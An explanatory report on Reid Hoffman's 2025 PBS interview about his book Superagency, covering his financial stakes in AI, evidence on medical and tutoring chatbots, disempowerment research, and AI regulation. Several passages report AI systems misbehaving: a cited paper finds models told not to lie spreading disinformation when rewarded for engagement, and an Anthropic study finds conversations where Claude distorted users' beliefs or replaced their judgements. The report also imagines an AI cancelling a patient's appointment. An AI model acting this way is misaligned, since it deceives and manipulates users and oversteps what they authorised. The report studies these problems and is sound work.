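# Reid Hoffman on Amanpour and Company about Superagency (2025)

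## The interview, the book and Hoffman's stake in AI

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and, later, the artificial intelligence companies Inflection AI and Manas AI. On 10 March 2025 he appeared on Amanpour and Company, an interview programme that the public broadcaster PBS and the New York station WNET launched with CNN in 2018. He discussed *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, which he wrote with Greg Beato, a writer on technology and culture. Hoffman argues that AI will give people more control over their lives and that society should learn to handle it by using it. He thinks early regulation should be narrow.

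The clip on PBS's page for *Reid Hoffman on What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future* (2025) runs 17 minutes and 40 seconds. Bianna Golodryga, who was anchoring, introduced AI as an issue "puzzling governments, investors, and ordinary people alike" and said that Hoffman believes it has many benefits. Walter Isaacson, a co-host of the programme and the biographer of Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, then asked all the questions, and Christiane Amanpour took no part.

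### The conversation

Isaacson began with the title. Agency, he suggested, means having the free will to make a plan and take an action. Did Hoffman mean that, and could computers do it? Hoffman replied that he was making no such claim for computers. The book is about human agency, "both individual and societal", and he allowed that philosophers might dispute the definition. A serviceable one is a person's ability to make choices and exert influence on their own life. Superagency is Hoffman's word for the gain when many people get a new ability at once, so that each benefits from the others' use of it as well as from their own. His example was the car, which also brings the doctor to the patient. He classes AI with the car as a general-purpose technology, one that changes many parts of an economy at once. (When Hoffman speaks of "agents" later in the interview, he means something else: software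 that acts on a user's behalf.)

Isaacson then read a sentence from the book about billions of people getting "equitable, hands-on access" to AI and asked why that mattered. Hoffman answered that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, uses the same iPhone as an Uber driver. He said that companies that design for billions of people raise everyone together, and that involving everyone helps society steer the technology. The example is good evidence about access to the product but not about anything else, including the gap between Cook's stake in Apple and the driver's.

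Hoffman explained his phrase "cognitive industrial revolution", which compares AI's effect on mental work with the effect of steam and machines on physical work. He said he chose it because industrialisation brought both benefits and painful adjustments. The middle class, modern medicine and mass education all depend on it, and societies responded to the adjustments with child labour laws and limits on the working week. (PBS's transcript has "try labor laws" here; the captions are correct.) He hoped for "more humanity and more grace" this time.

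When Isaacson asked which transition rules AI needs, Hoffman named none. He conceded that AI will replace some workers, such as customer service staff who follow a script, and predicted that many other jobs will change. A job that once required twenty skills might now require eight of them and five new ones. He expected graphic designers to need visual thinking more than a steady hand. He wanted more AI from companies and government, of a kind that helps people learn the new skills or find other work. That may be useful, but child labour laws and the working week limited what employers could do, and Hoffman proposed no comparable limits.

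When Isaacson asked how AI would expand what it means to be human, Hoffman said that people are "more homo techne than homo sapiens", a species that evolves through its tools, and called AI an "informational GPS" for finding one's way through medicine, work or education. Isaacson then asked what could go right. The transcript quotes him as saying "I know you talk about Madison", but the captions give "medicine", which fits his next words, about cancer research. Hoffman mentioned Manas, which he founded with the cancer researcher Siddhartha Mukherjee to speed up drug discovery. He said that AI could sooner provide a medical assistant in every pocket, a tutor on every subject and a legal assistant for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and that "ChatGPT, Copilot, et cetera" could already help someone understand a rental contract. When Isaacson asked for something less obvious, Hoffman pointed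 to the coding tools of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models of the day. He expected everyone to have a software engineer on call within a few years, even if only to build a game to play with friends.

Isaacson's hardest question was about social media, which seems to have left people with less control over their lives. Hoffman neither disputed this nor explained it, although he co-founded a social network. He described a personal AI agent that would serve the user's interests, for example by suggesting sources to check or warning of a fraudulent phone call. He gave a similar answer on disinformation. He said that what counts as disinformation is "a deeply political topic", but that an agent could show someone reading a scare story about vaccines what the studies found and what their challengers say. He hoped that people who had come to trust an agent with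 their health and their leases would also trust it on facts.

Isaacson, who had just come back from Europe, said earlier AI summits had been about how to regulate the technology. But around the time of the Paris summit, he said, Europeans were "totally panicked" that too many rules would hinder the French company Mistral. Hoffman wanted the first rules to be "very focused" on criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and said lesser faults could be corrected later.

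Isaacson then asked Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor who backed Kamala Harris in 2024, why so many of his "tech bro friends" had flocked to Donald Trump's Washington, and whether their seats in front of the cabinet at the inauguration worried him. Hoffman said it was good for any government, including "our current administration", to talk closely with the technology industry. If one party argues that the industry is good and the other that it is bad, he said, the industry will lean towards the first. He didn't address the inauguration. He attributed the shift to which party appreciates technology and left out what companies might want from a government. He was familiar with that subject, having said during the campaign that he hoped Harris would replace Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law.

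He was blunter about Trump himself. Hoffman had helped fund the writer E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Trump for defamation and battery, in which a jury awarded her $5 million in 2023. When Isaacson asked whether he feared revenge, Hoffman said, "Well, of course I do". He cited Trump's removal of the security detail of Mark Milley, a retired general whom Iran had targeted, and asked what else a president who would do that might do. GeekWire (2026) reports that eight months later, in November 2025, Trump called for an investigation of the late financier Jeffrey Epstein's ties to Hoffman and other Democrats, and the Justice Department said it would conduct one. Hoffman called the scrutiny baseless and politically motivated. According to GeekWire, he was not accused of wrongdoing, though the released files suggested he had more contact with Epstein than he had acknowledged.

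Isaacson closed with the book's case for keeping America's lead in AI, and Hoffman with a slogan: "we want A.I. to be American intelligence".

Several subjects that dominate other arguments about AI never came up. Neither man mentioned existential risk, which covers human extinction and a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Neither mentioned alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Hoffman came closest to these subjects when he said that regulators should make sure "we don't make some critical large error", without elaborating, and when he remarked in passing that people once debated whether cars would destroy human society. Isaacson did not ask about pause letters, the public statements from 2023 onward that call for a halt to the development of the most capable AI. He also did not ask about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can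 download, run and alter. Neither man used the phrase "iterative deployment", which Hoffman and Beato take from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to describe releasing a technology to the public in stages and correcting it based on what its use reveals. Hoffman did express the idea when he said that developers can adjust for errors "as we iterate and develop".

These gaps probably come more from Isaacson's questions than from any reluctance on Hoffman's part. In late January, the host of the Council on Foreign Relations event *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* asked him to argue the case for catastrophe as if in a debating club. Hoffman did so readily and said he talks to people who believe it.

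### The book

Authors Equity published *Superagency* on 28 January 2025. Its thesis starts from people's fears about AI. Hoffman told the Council that these fears, whether about data, jobs or the health of democracy, are all fears of losing agency, and that earlier generations had the same fears about the printing press, electricity and the car. Each of those technologies eventually expanded what people could do, and he and Beato expect AI to do the same.

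*Superagency* sorts opinion about AI into four camps. Doomers fear that AI will wipe out humanity and want to stop it. Gloomers think AI is coming whatever anyone does and expect nearer-term harms, such as mass job loss. Zoomers want as much of the technology as possible, as fast as possible. Bloomers, among whom Hoffman counts himself, want to move fast while steering the technology. At the Council, Hoffman denied that "doomer" was name-calling, saying that the people it describes use the word for themselves. He also said the steering is mainly for managing the transition, the risk that worries him most. He gave the example of the printing press, which made modern science possible but was followed by nearly a century of religious war.

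The scheme is handy, and this report uses its labels, but it groups people by both what they predict and what they want done, and the two don't always go together. Someone who wants the pocket medical assistant, thinks extinction is a real possibility and would accept a delay to reduce the risk fits none of the four camps. The scheme also makes the authors' own camp the only one that wants both the benefits and some care about the risks.

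*Superagency* became a New York Times bestseller, but Kirkus Reviews called it "largely sophomoric" and accused Hoffman and Beato of hyperbole, hasty generalisation and false dichotomies. Its main example is the book's comparison of regulating language models to outlawing robbery, which reduces muggings but doesn't guarantee that nobody gets mugged. Kirkus objects that the two domains carry very different risks. That is true, but in the quoted sentence Hoffman and Beato claim only that no rule removes all risk. The comparison would mislead a reader who used it to judge how much AI regulation is enough, because a mugging harms one person at a time, while a failure in a widely used AI system could harm many at once.

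Kirkus also presents the book as an attempt to persuade readers that regulating the industry is undemocratic and inhibits progress. Hoffman was milder in person. He told the Council that President Biden's executive order on AI was "very well developed" and proposed that AI companies submit to outside audits whose results the government could inspect. The reviewer's last jibe, that the text at times reads as if an AI wrote it, is based on little more than Beato's acknowledgement of "endless conversations" with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini during the drafting.

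### What Hoffman owns and where he sits

Hoffman disclosed part of his stake in AI during the interview. He named Manas as a company he had co-founded and spoke of the excitement of being "an inventor and investor in these things". He also recommended ChatGPT and Copilot for reading a lease, but nobody mentioned on air that he had been an early backer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or that he was then on the board of Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

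Hoffman's connection to Microsoft dates from 2016, when the company bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion. He joined Microsoft's board the next year. In June 2026 he told the company that he would not seek re-election. Microsoft said his decision was not due to any disagreement, according to *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board* (Kachwala, 2026). His term ends with the annual meeting in December 2026.

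Hoffman's ties to OpenAI go back further, to its founding as a nonprofit in 2015. When Elon Musk left its board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution". A year later, OpenAI (2019) listed Hoffman's charitable foundation among the investors in its new for-profit arm. Returns on that stake would go to the foundation, not to Hoffman himself. He also became a director of OpenAI; Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, finds him in the public filing for 2020.

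Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, because his venture capital firm, Greylock, was backing companies that paid for OpenAI's tools (Malay Mail, 2023). But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had insisted that he go. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, and its account doesn't rule out Hoffman's.

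Hoffman's interests overlapped largely because of Inflection AI, which he had founded in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Inflection built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi, so Hoffman, a Microsoft director, now had a company that competed with Microsoft's Copilot and the OpenAI models it ran on. Fortune (2023) used him as an example in an article on conflicts of interest in technology boardrooms, in which governance experts said that some of Silicon Valley's most powerful figures should step down. The rivalry ended in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and signed a licensing deal with Inflection that was reportedly worth $650 million.

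Manas is Hoffman's newest AI interest and, by his account, now his main one. He announced it the day before *Superagency* came out, with about $25 million in funding. By June 2026 it had raised more than $50 million, according to The Next Web's *Reid Hoffman leaves Microsoft's board to go 'founder mode'* (2026), and he gave his work at Manas as the reason for leaving Microsoft's board.

Disclosing the essentials would have taken one sentence. Deven Parekh, the host at the Council, began by telling the audience that Hoffman was on Microsoft's board and had invested early in OpenAI, and said that people about to hear a talk on AI ought to know it. Hoffman added that he had also co-founded AI companies. Later that day, when a questioner raised electric aircraft, he volunteered that he had invested in the field and perhaps should not talk about it at length.

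Hoffman has also answered the charge of self-interest directly. He told the Council that when he described AI as an economic race with China, people would reply that he was speaking "as an industrialist" who wanted to keep operating and investing at speed. He answered, "I'm saying this for society and our industry", and took the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that month as proof. DeepSeek's success supports his claim that Chinese competitors are serious. It doesn't show whether the policies that suit AI companies in such a race also suit everyone else, and Hoffman himself names the industry as a beneficiary.

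His other defence was that AI policy needs people from the industry because "nobody else actually really understands it". If so, that is as good a reason to tell viewers what Hoffman owns as it is to invite him on television. Viewers can check his history of the car, but when he says that a medical assistant in every pocket is within "line of sight", they are relying on an insider's judgement of products from which he or his companies may profit.

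## The claim that AI increases human agency

Hoffman bases his claim on a pattern he sees in earlier technology. A tool gives its owner a new power, and the owner benefits further when other people have it too, as when a doctor with a car can make house calls. He argues that AI will do the same for anyone trying to find their way through information.

Hoffman acknowledges that technology can also reduce some kinds of agency. "The agency to ride my horse down the street gets diminished," he told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, while the agency to travel further grows. This is sensible, but the balance can differ from person to person. Once shops and employers move to places that only drivers can reach, someone without a car can do less than before. Other people's new abilities also aren't always as welcome as the doctor's. Hoffman told Isaacson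 about criminals who use AI to pose as a relative on the phone and ask for money.

Hoffman offers "homo techne" as a deeper basis for the pattern. He told Isaacson that human genes have barely changed in 4,000 years of recorded history, while tools such as his glasses have changed what people can do. *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the introduction to Hoffman and Beato's book, adds that tools end up shaping the people who make them. This is good evidence that technology changes people, but not that it changes them for the better. Hoffman and Beato seem to accept this, since they want society to steer with a "techno-humanist compass" towards technologies that broadly increase agency, and steering would be unnecessary if every technology did that.

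The "informational GPS" is the part of Hoffman's argument specific to AI. GPS finds the way to a destination the driver picks, and Hoffman expects AI to do the same for a patient with a symptom or a tenant with a lease. The comparison works well when the user knows what they want and can tell whether they got it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower people, also uses GPS as an example, in a way that favours Hoffman. It argues that someone who gains GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing any power over their life.

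Hoffman's car example works less well when people ask AI what to do. A car doesn't choose or argue for a destination, but an AI system can persuade a patient to put off seeing a doctor and, if it has access to their calendar, cancel the appointment. The company that trains the system can also change the system's advice to millions of people at once. How much AI increases agency therefore depends partly on who influences people's decisions, which the example leaves out.

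### Whose side the agent is on

Isaacson came close to this question when he asked about social media. Hoffman answered by describing an agent "on your side", which did not yet exist, and did not say why the earlier products had failed their users. People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, a review of *Superagency*, makes the same complaint about the book and asks whether it mistakes convenience for empowerment. The omission matters because whatever caused those failures might also affect AI agents. If social media companies served users badly because they earned money from attention, a company that earns money the same way could also build an agent that isn't on the user's side.

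In a later conversation on Hoffman's podcast, Aza Raskin argued that the better a technology understands people, the better it can both serve and exploit them. Raskin invented infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts as a user reaches the bottom of a page. He now works with the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the attention business, which republished the conversation as *FEED DROP*. He said that doctors and lawyers also know far more than their clients and could take advantage of them, but a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interest, forbids it. Raskin wants the same duty to apply to technology that has intimate knowledge of its users.

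Hoffman never said whether he would accept such a duty. He agreed that some people behave addictively on social media, but said critics had raised similar worries about television, which also produced good things. He defended using game-like features to draw people into productive interactions, and said he had not built LinkedIn to pursue engagement for its own sake. When Raskin said AI companies had an incentive to keep people talking, Hoffman replied that OpenAI did not yet have a business model based on engagement. Raskin answered that having more users raises OpenAI's valuation, which helps it buy talent and computing power, and Hoffman conceded the point about valuation.

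Hoffman and Raskin agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Hoffman wanted technology companies to give audited answers to set questions about their products' effects, with some answers given confidentially to the government. He also wanted stronger protection for children, including reports to their parents. These measures would help outsiders find out whether an agent was serving its users, but wouldn't require it to, as Raskin's duty would. It is hard to see what "on your side" means without a duty like this, since the maker of any agent can promise loyalty.

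A duty wouldn't solve everything, because professionals who owe one still sometimes overtreat or overcharge people who can't check their work. An agent that helps people check would therefore be valuable. Hoffman had hoped to build a trusted agent at Inflection, but he told Goldman that the company gave up the plan after concluding that startups could not keep training such large models. If he was right about the cost, most people will get their agents from the largest technology companies or from businesses that depend on those companies' models.

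Hoffman's answer on disinformation depends even more on trust. He hopes that people who come to trust an AI agent on health and leases will also trust it on facts, but people can extend their trust this way whether or not the agent has earned it on the new subject. *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper Raskin cited, had AI systems compete for sales and attention after telling them not to lie. He recalled that an 8% rise in engagement came with 188% more disinformation. An agent that people pay to check facts would have different incentives from systems trying to win over an audience, but the experiment does suggest that AI systems may not follow an instruction to be honest when the developer rewards something else.

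### The medical assistant

Hoffman told Raskin that a medical assistant could be on every phone within months if the liability laws were right. Raskin saw "almost all upside" in the idea. Researchers have now tested several versions of it.

In the best-known trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. They randomly assigned some participants to use one of three chatbots and let the rest use any other method; most of these used a search engine. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the chatbots alone identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right action 56% of the time. People using the same chatbots identified less than 35% of the conditions and chose the right action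 about 44% of the time. People who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time.

The problems came mostly from how participants and chatbots communicated. Participants often didn't know which details to give and struggled to separate good advice from bad when a chatbot offered both, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Small differences in wording also changed the answers. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly having the worst headache ever, and the chatbot correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the chatbot said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room.

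These models date from late 2024, and the participants were acting out illnesses they had read about, whereas a person with a real headache knows whether it came on suddenly. Still, the chatbots already had the medical knowledge, so more of it would not necessarily have helped, but asking users better questions might have.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility at Google. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information first and were about 28% more accurate on average. Among 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a clinician, SymptomAI's list of five likely conditions was more likely to include that diagnosis than the lists of doctors who read the same conversation (odds ratio 2.56). The doctors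 could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so this comparison is narrow. And because everyone used AI, the trial can't show whether people made better decisions than they would have without it. But it does suggest that developers can fix much of what went wrong at Oxford.

Another Google team studied something closer to agency, which is how well a chatbot can prepare patients to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that guided people step by step towards a list of questions for their doctor. The analysis covered 802 American adults. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of the people with the guided version felt prepared for their visit, against 57.0% with the plain one. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the conversations also preferred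 the guided version overall. Feeling more in control has some value in itself, but the patients' ratings of individual conversations had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China, in which researchers randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it attached a caution 87.6% of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The care that patients received shifted in the same direction as the advice. Among those offered the chatbot, the share who got a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the researchers estimate that the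 effect on actual users was several times larger.

By Hoffman's definition, these patients gained agency because they had more influence over their treatment. But the chatbot's developers had helped choose the direction in which patients used that influence. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's lean to fear of liability, since a developer could be sued over a harmful drug recommendation, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. The lean may have done some good, because doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term. They don't claim to know whether patients ended up better off. Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

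The same experiment also provides a rare test of superagency, the idea that people benefit from other people's use of AI. If the idea is right, doctors who saw patients with the chatbot might also have changed how they treated patients without it. Chen and colleagues found no such change in this hospital, where the chatbot affected care only for the patients who used it. So few patients used it that doctors may not have had enough reason to change their habits, and wider use could still produce the effect.

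### The tutor

The evidence for a tutor on every subject is thin relative to the number of papers. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers that found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

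The GPS comparison is misleading here because drivers usually don't mind arriving without having learned the route, but a student who gets a finished essay without learning to write one has missed the purpose of the exercise. A good tutor would sometimes have to withhold what the student asks for, and a company that wants satisfied customers may be reluctant to build such a tutor.

### Control in everyday conversations

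Sharma and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, looked for loss of control in ordinary use of Claude, the company's own product. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In some, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

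Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If there were 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Hoffman's examples of a coding assistant and a medical assistant therefore carry quite different levels of risk.

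These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what people did next. They had no comparison with people who took the same problem to a friend, which matters because friends also tell people what they want to hear. But the researchers could also have missed actual harm, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to report it.

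In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is the most awkward result for Hoffman, who told Goldman that "broadly, the market can choose" which products to adopt, though he called cigarettes and opioids more challenging cases. Leaving the choice to the market works if people can tell which products increase their agency. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, its popularity is weak evidence that it helps them, and companies that train their models on user approval may make the problem worse.

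Sharma and colleagues would also not call someone empowered who acts effectively on values that another party has manipulated. The definition of agency in *Superagency* lacks this distinction. It requires only choices and influence, so it would seem to count this person as having plenty of agency. Requiring that the choices reflect the person's own values would bring the definition closer to what Hoffman seems to want, though it would also make his claim harder to prove.

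### Twenty skills, then thirteen

In Hoffman's example of a changing job, the worker can drop twelve of twenty skills and must learn five new ones. This is liberating for a graphic designer with a good eye and an unsteady hand, but it is a loss for one whose steady hand was the reason clients paid more, even if the job survives. Hoffman hopes that the same person will do the new job, with AI to help them retrain. But employers will decide whether that happens, and his example only covers somebody who already has a job.

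Young people looking for their first job are in a weaker position, and the evidence about them is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI was at least not the only cause. Both findings could be right, since they use different measures and may reflect different labour markets. Neither supports a forecast of general job loss, and both are so far compatible with Hoffman's view that AI will change more jobs than it eliminates. But if AI caused the gap reported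 in *No Widespread Displacement*, some people would never get the chance to exchange old skills for new ones.

### Individual gains and collective losses

Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a different kind of objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could collectively lose influence over society even if AI helped everyone who used it. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI will progressively outcompete people for their roles in the economy and culture, and as people become less central to those systems, they will become less able to keep those systems in line with human values.

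A company that replaces its accountants with AI can cut its costs and charge its customers less, and both the company and its customers have made a reasonable choice. But accountants can refuse to falsify the books or threaten to leave, and a government that relies on their taxes has a reason to listen to them. If AI replaces workers in most occupations, people may have better tools than ever but much less bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues add that this process could begin before AI works alone. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people without AI, even if the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully.

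This is a forecast, and studies of individual patients or conversations can't confirm or refute it. It could prove wrong if AI continues to complement human work, or if elections and laws keep protecting people whose labour employers no longer need. But it challenges the assumption in Hoffman's car and doctor examples that individual gains in agency add up to a gain for society.

Hoffman and Beato ask what happens to human agency if AI becomes able to replace people entirely, and whether society should delay that day. They answer that people can protect their agency only by "actively participating" in how the technology develops. Participation would help if it gave people a real say. But when Goldman suggested that humanity could decide how much pain to accept from AI, Hoffman said he had never seen such a decision happen. In his account, some people build products and others choose whether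 to adopt them, which leaves most people to influence AI mainly as customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that customers could each choose sensibly and still lose power collectively.

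## Learning by release and regulating narrowly

Hoffman and Beato recommend iterative deployment, in which many people use a release, some of them run into faults, and the developer corrects those faults in the next release. Customers therefore find faults in products as well as choosing them.

The case for learning by release is that nobody can foresee all the ways people will use a general-purpose technology, so rules written in advance will guard against some dangers that never come and miss others that do. "You only really discover by going down the road," Hoffman said in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman on AI ‘Superagency’*. For the same reason, the book recommends a compass over a blueprint, meaning a direction, towards more human agency, without a fixed route or result.

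Hoffman and Beato say this makes it easier to change "pace, direction, and even strategy" when new evidence calls for it. The loop therefore allows for slowing down in principle, though Hoffman rarely recommends it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, reports that Hoffman told a conference in December that slowing down does not make anyone better at prediction. He is right that waiting alone teaches little, but a developer can use the time to run tests or repair weak defences, neither of which requires a forecast.

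### Access for billions

When Isaacson asked why billions of people need hands-on access, Hoffman cited both fairness and learning. More kinds of users bring more kinds of problems, and a tenant in Lagos will find faults that an engineer in California would miss. Hoffman also told Masters of Scale that a company's customers, investors and employees, along with the employees' families, form networks that supply "the consent of the governed". That is a stretch, because customers can't vote a company out the way citizens can a government. They can only leave, and someone whose landlord or employer uses the product can't even do that.

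Hoffman compared AI to the iPhone, which is the same for Tim Cook and an Uber driver. The comparison was already imperfect when he made it on air, because OpenAI was charging $200 a month for its best ChatGPT plan. It became weaker in April 2026. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic was so worried about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model that it delayed general release and gave the model only to selected corporations, so that they could develop defences first. Apple was one of them, so Cook's company had a model that the Uber driver could not use. Hoffman wants AI to be equally available and also kept away from criminals, but if Anthropic was right, as it may well have been, keeping AI from criminals can mean giving up equal access.

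### The worst cases first

Discussing the Paris summit, Isaacson asked how anyone can regulate AI when companies in China, France and the United States are all competing to build it. Hoffman said on PBS that regulation should begin with malicious users and critical large errors. His answer mostly addressed what the first rules should cover, not how to regulate amid that competition. He named hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that AI systems produce, among the lesser faults that developers could correct later.

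He also welcomed European countries' help in shaping AI, because any one culture "only has its own lens". He had been less gracious in January at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he compared AI to a football match between China and America in which the European Union wanted to be the referee. He said to laughter that "the referee never wins", but both teams would still want one.

Starting with the gravest dangers is sensible, but how grave a hallucination is depends on where it occurs. An invented film release date hardly matters, while an invented drug dose could kill someone. Hoffman told the Council that regulators should look at the "application layer", meaning the products people use, more than at the underlying technology. That would let them treat the two errors differently, although he didn't apply the idea to hallucinations.

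Hoffman also told the Council that regulators should define a harm, measure it and charge companies more as it grows. His example was terrorist videos on social media. A conventional rule might delay every post by fifteen minutes. Hoffman would instead charge a platform little if one person saw such a video, more if 10,000 did and more again at 100,000, with auditors checking the numbers. The platform could then look for the cheapest way to limit views, which it probably understands better than a regulator does. Few companies would welcome a fine that rises with the number of viewers, although Kirkus Reviews calls the book's ideas "industry-friendly".

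This is probably Hoffman's best proposal on regulation, but it suits harms that are individually small and that officials can count. It does much less about the dangers he puts first. A fine imposed after a terrorist has used AI to make a pathogen is too late, and the damage could exceed anything the company can pay. For these cases he wants companies to have safety plans and to be able to tell the government which disasters they are trying to prevent, what they have done about them and what they are learning.

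President Biden's executive order of October 2023 similarly required developers to share safety test results. Hoffman called it "exactly the kind of approach we should be taking" (Sternlicht, 2023). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but Hoffman told the Council that most of the companies would continue the safety work anyway. Yet in an interview published the same week (Fortune, 2025), he agreed with Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease Biden's regulation of technology. The two positions are compatible if he mainly had other rules in mind, such as the competition policy he disliked, but he didn't say so.

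Hoffman is stricter about open-weight models than his general optimism suggests. He spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, but he told the Council that publishing a model's weights differs from publishing ordinary source code, which outsiders can read and make safer. In his view, weights offer no real analytic benefit, and anyone can alter the model to give advice on making anthrax. He understates the benefit, since many safety researchers study open-weight models because they can look inside them. His caution still follows from his own method, because a developer can't correct a model that strangers have downloaded.

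In December 2026 Hoffman gave a possible example, the October attacks that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought the attackers had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits, but said he had no inside information. Lichtenberg reports that France blamed a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that Iran denies it. Hoffman proposed putting more computing power and effort into defence, without stopping AI development in cybersecurity.

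### What happened with cars

Cars are Hoffman's main evidence that a society can release a dangerous technology and make it safer through use. He told Sternlicht's audience in 2023 that nobody would have cars today if society had considered only the crashes. He also often recalls that early cars needed a person walking in front with a flag, a rule he says "we got rid of" very quickly. Britain's rule lasted longer than that. Parliament passed it for steam-powered road vehicles in 1865, dropped the flag in 1878 and stopped requiring a walker for light cars only in 1896. Still, a rule written for heavy steam engines had ended up restricting light cars, which supports Hoffman's worry about regulating too early.

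The death rates partly support him. About 24 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven in 1921, and about 5.5 in 1966, when Congress passed the first law to set federal safety standards for new cars. The rate was 1.19 in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. So it fell by more than three quarters before the federal standards and by more than three quarters again after them.

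Manufacturers don't deserve all the credit for the earlier fall, because states licensed drivers, set speed limits and built better roads, and doctors got better at treating injuries. The rate had also stopped falling by the early 1960s. Because Americans drove about 17 times as far in 1966 as in 1921, annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 51,000 even as each mile became safer. AI use is also growing fast, so its total harm could rise even if each use becomes safer.

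Seat belts are a difficult case in this history. Ford sold them as an option on its 1956 models, but federal rules did not require them in new cars until 1968, and no state made people wear them until New York did in 1984. The delay led to many avoidable deaths. According to a federal estimate cited in a presentation at MIT, vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, and seat belts account for more than half of that total. Hoffman concedes that the industry pushed back against seat belts and that the government was right to insist. The problem was already clear from years of crashes, but manufacturers lacked a reason to fix it because many of their executives believed that safety did not sell.

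Regulators had to learn from experience too. They required many 1974 models to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974. Hoffman could fairly cite this as a case for adjusting rules as well as products, though it took a law to put seat belts in every car.

### One user in a million

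Suppose an AI product seriously harms one user in a million each week. A week-long trial with 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including a single case. A year-long trial would have about a 40% chance, and the researchers might still attribute a single case to chance. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The same fault would harm about 1,200 of them a week. Release would expose a fault that the trial would probably miss, but users would continue to be harmed until the company fixed it.

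OpenAI could harm fewer people by releasing the product in stages. If it started with 1% of its users, the fault would harm about 12 people a week, which might be enough for an attentive company to see a pattern. The argument from learning therefore supports releasing the product to millions of people before billions. Releasing it to billions immediately needs a different justification, such as the good that a staged release would delay.

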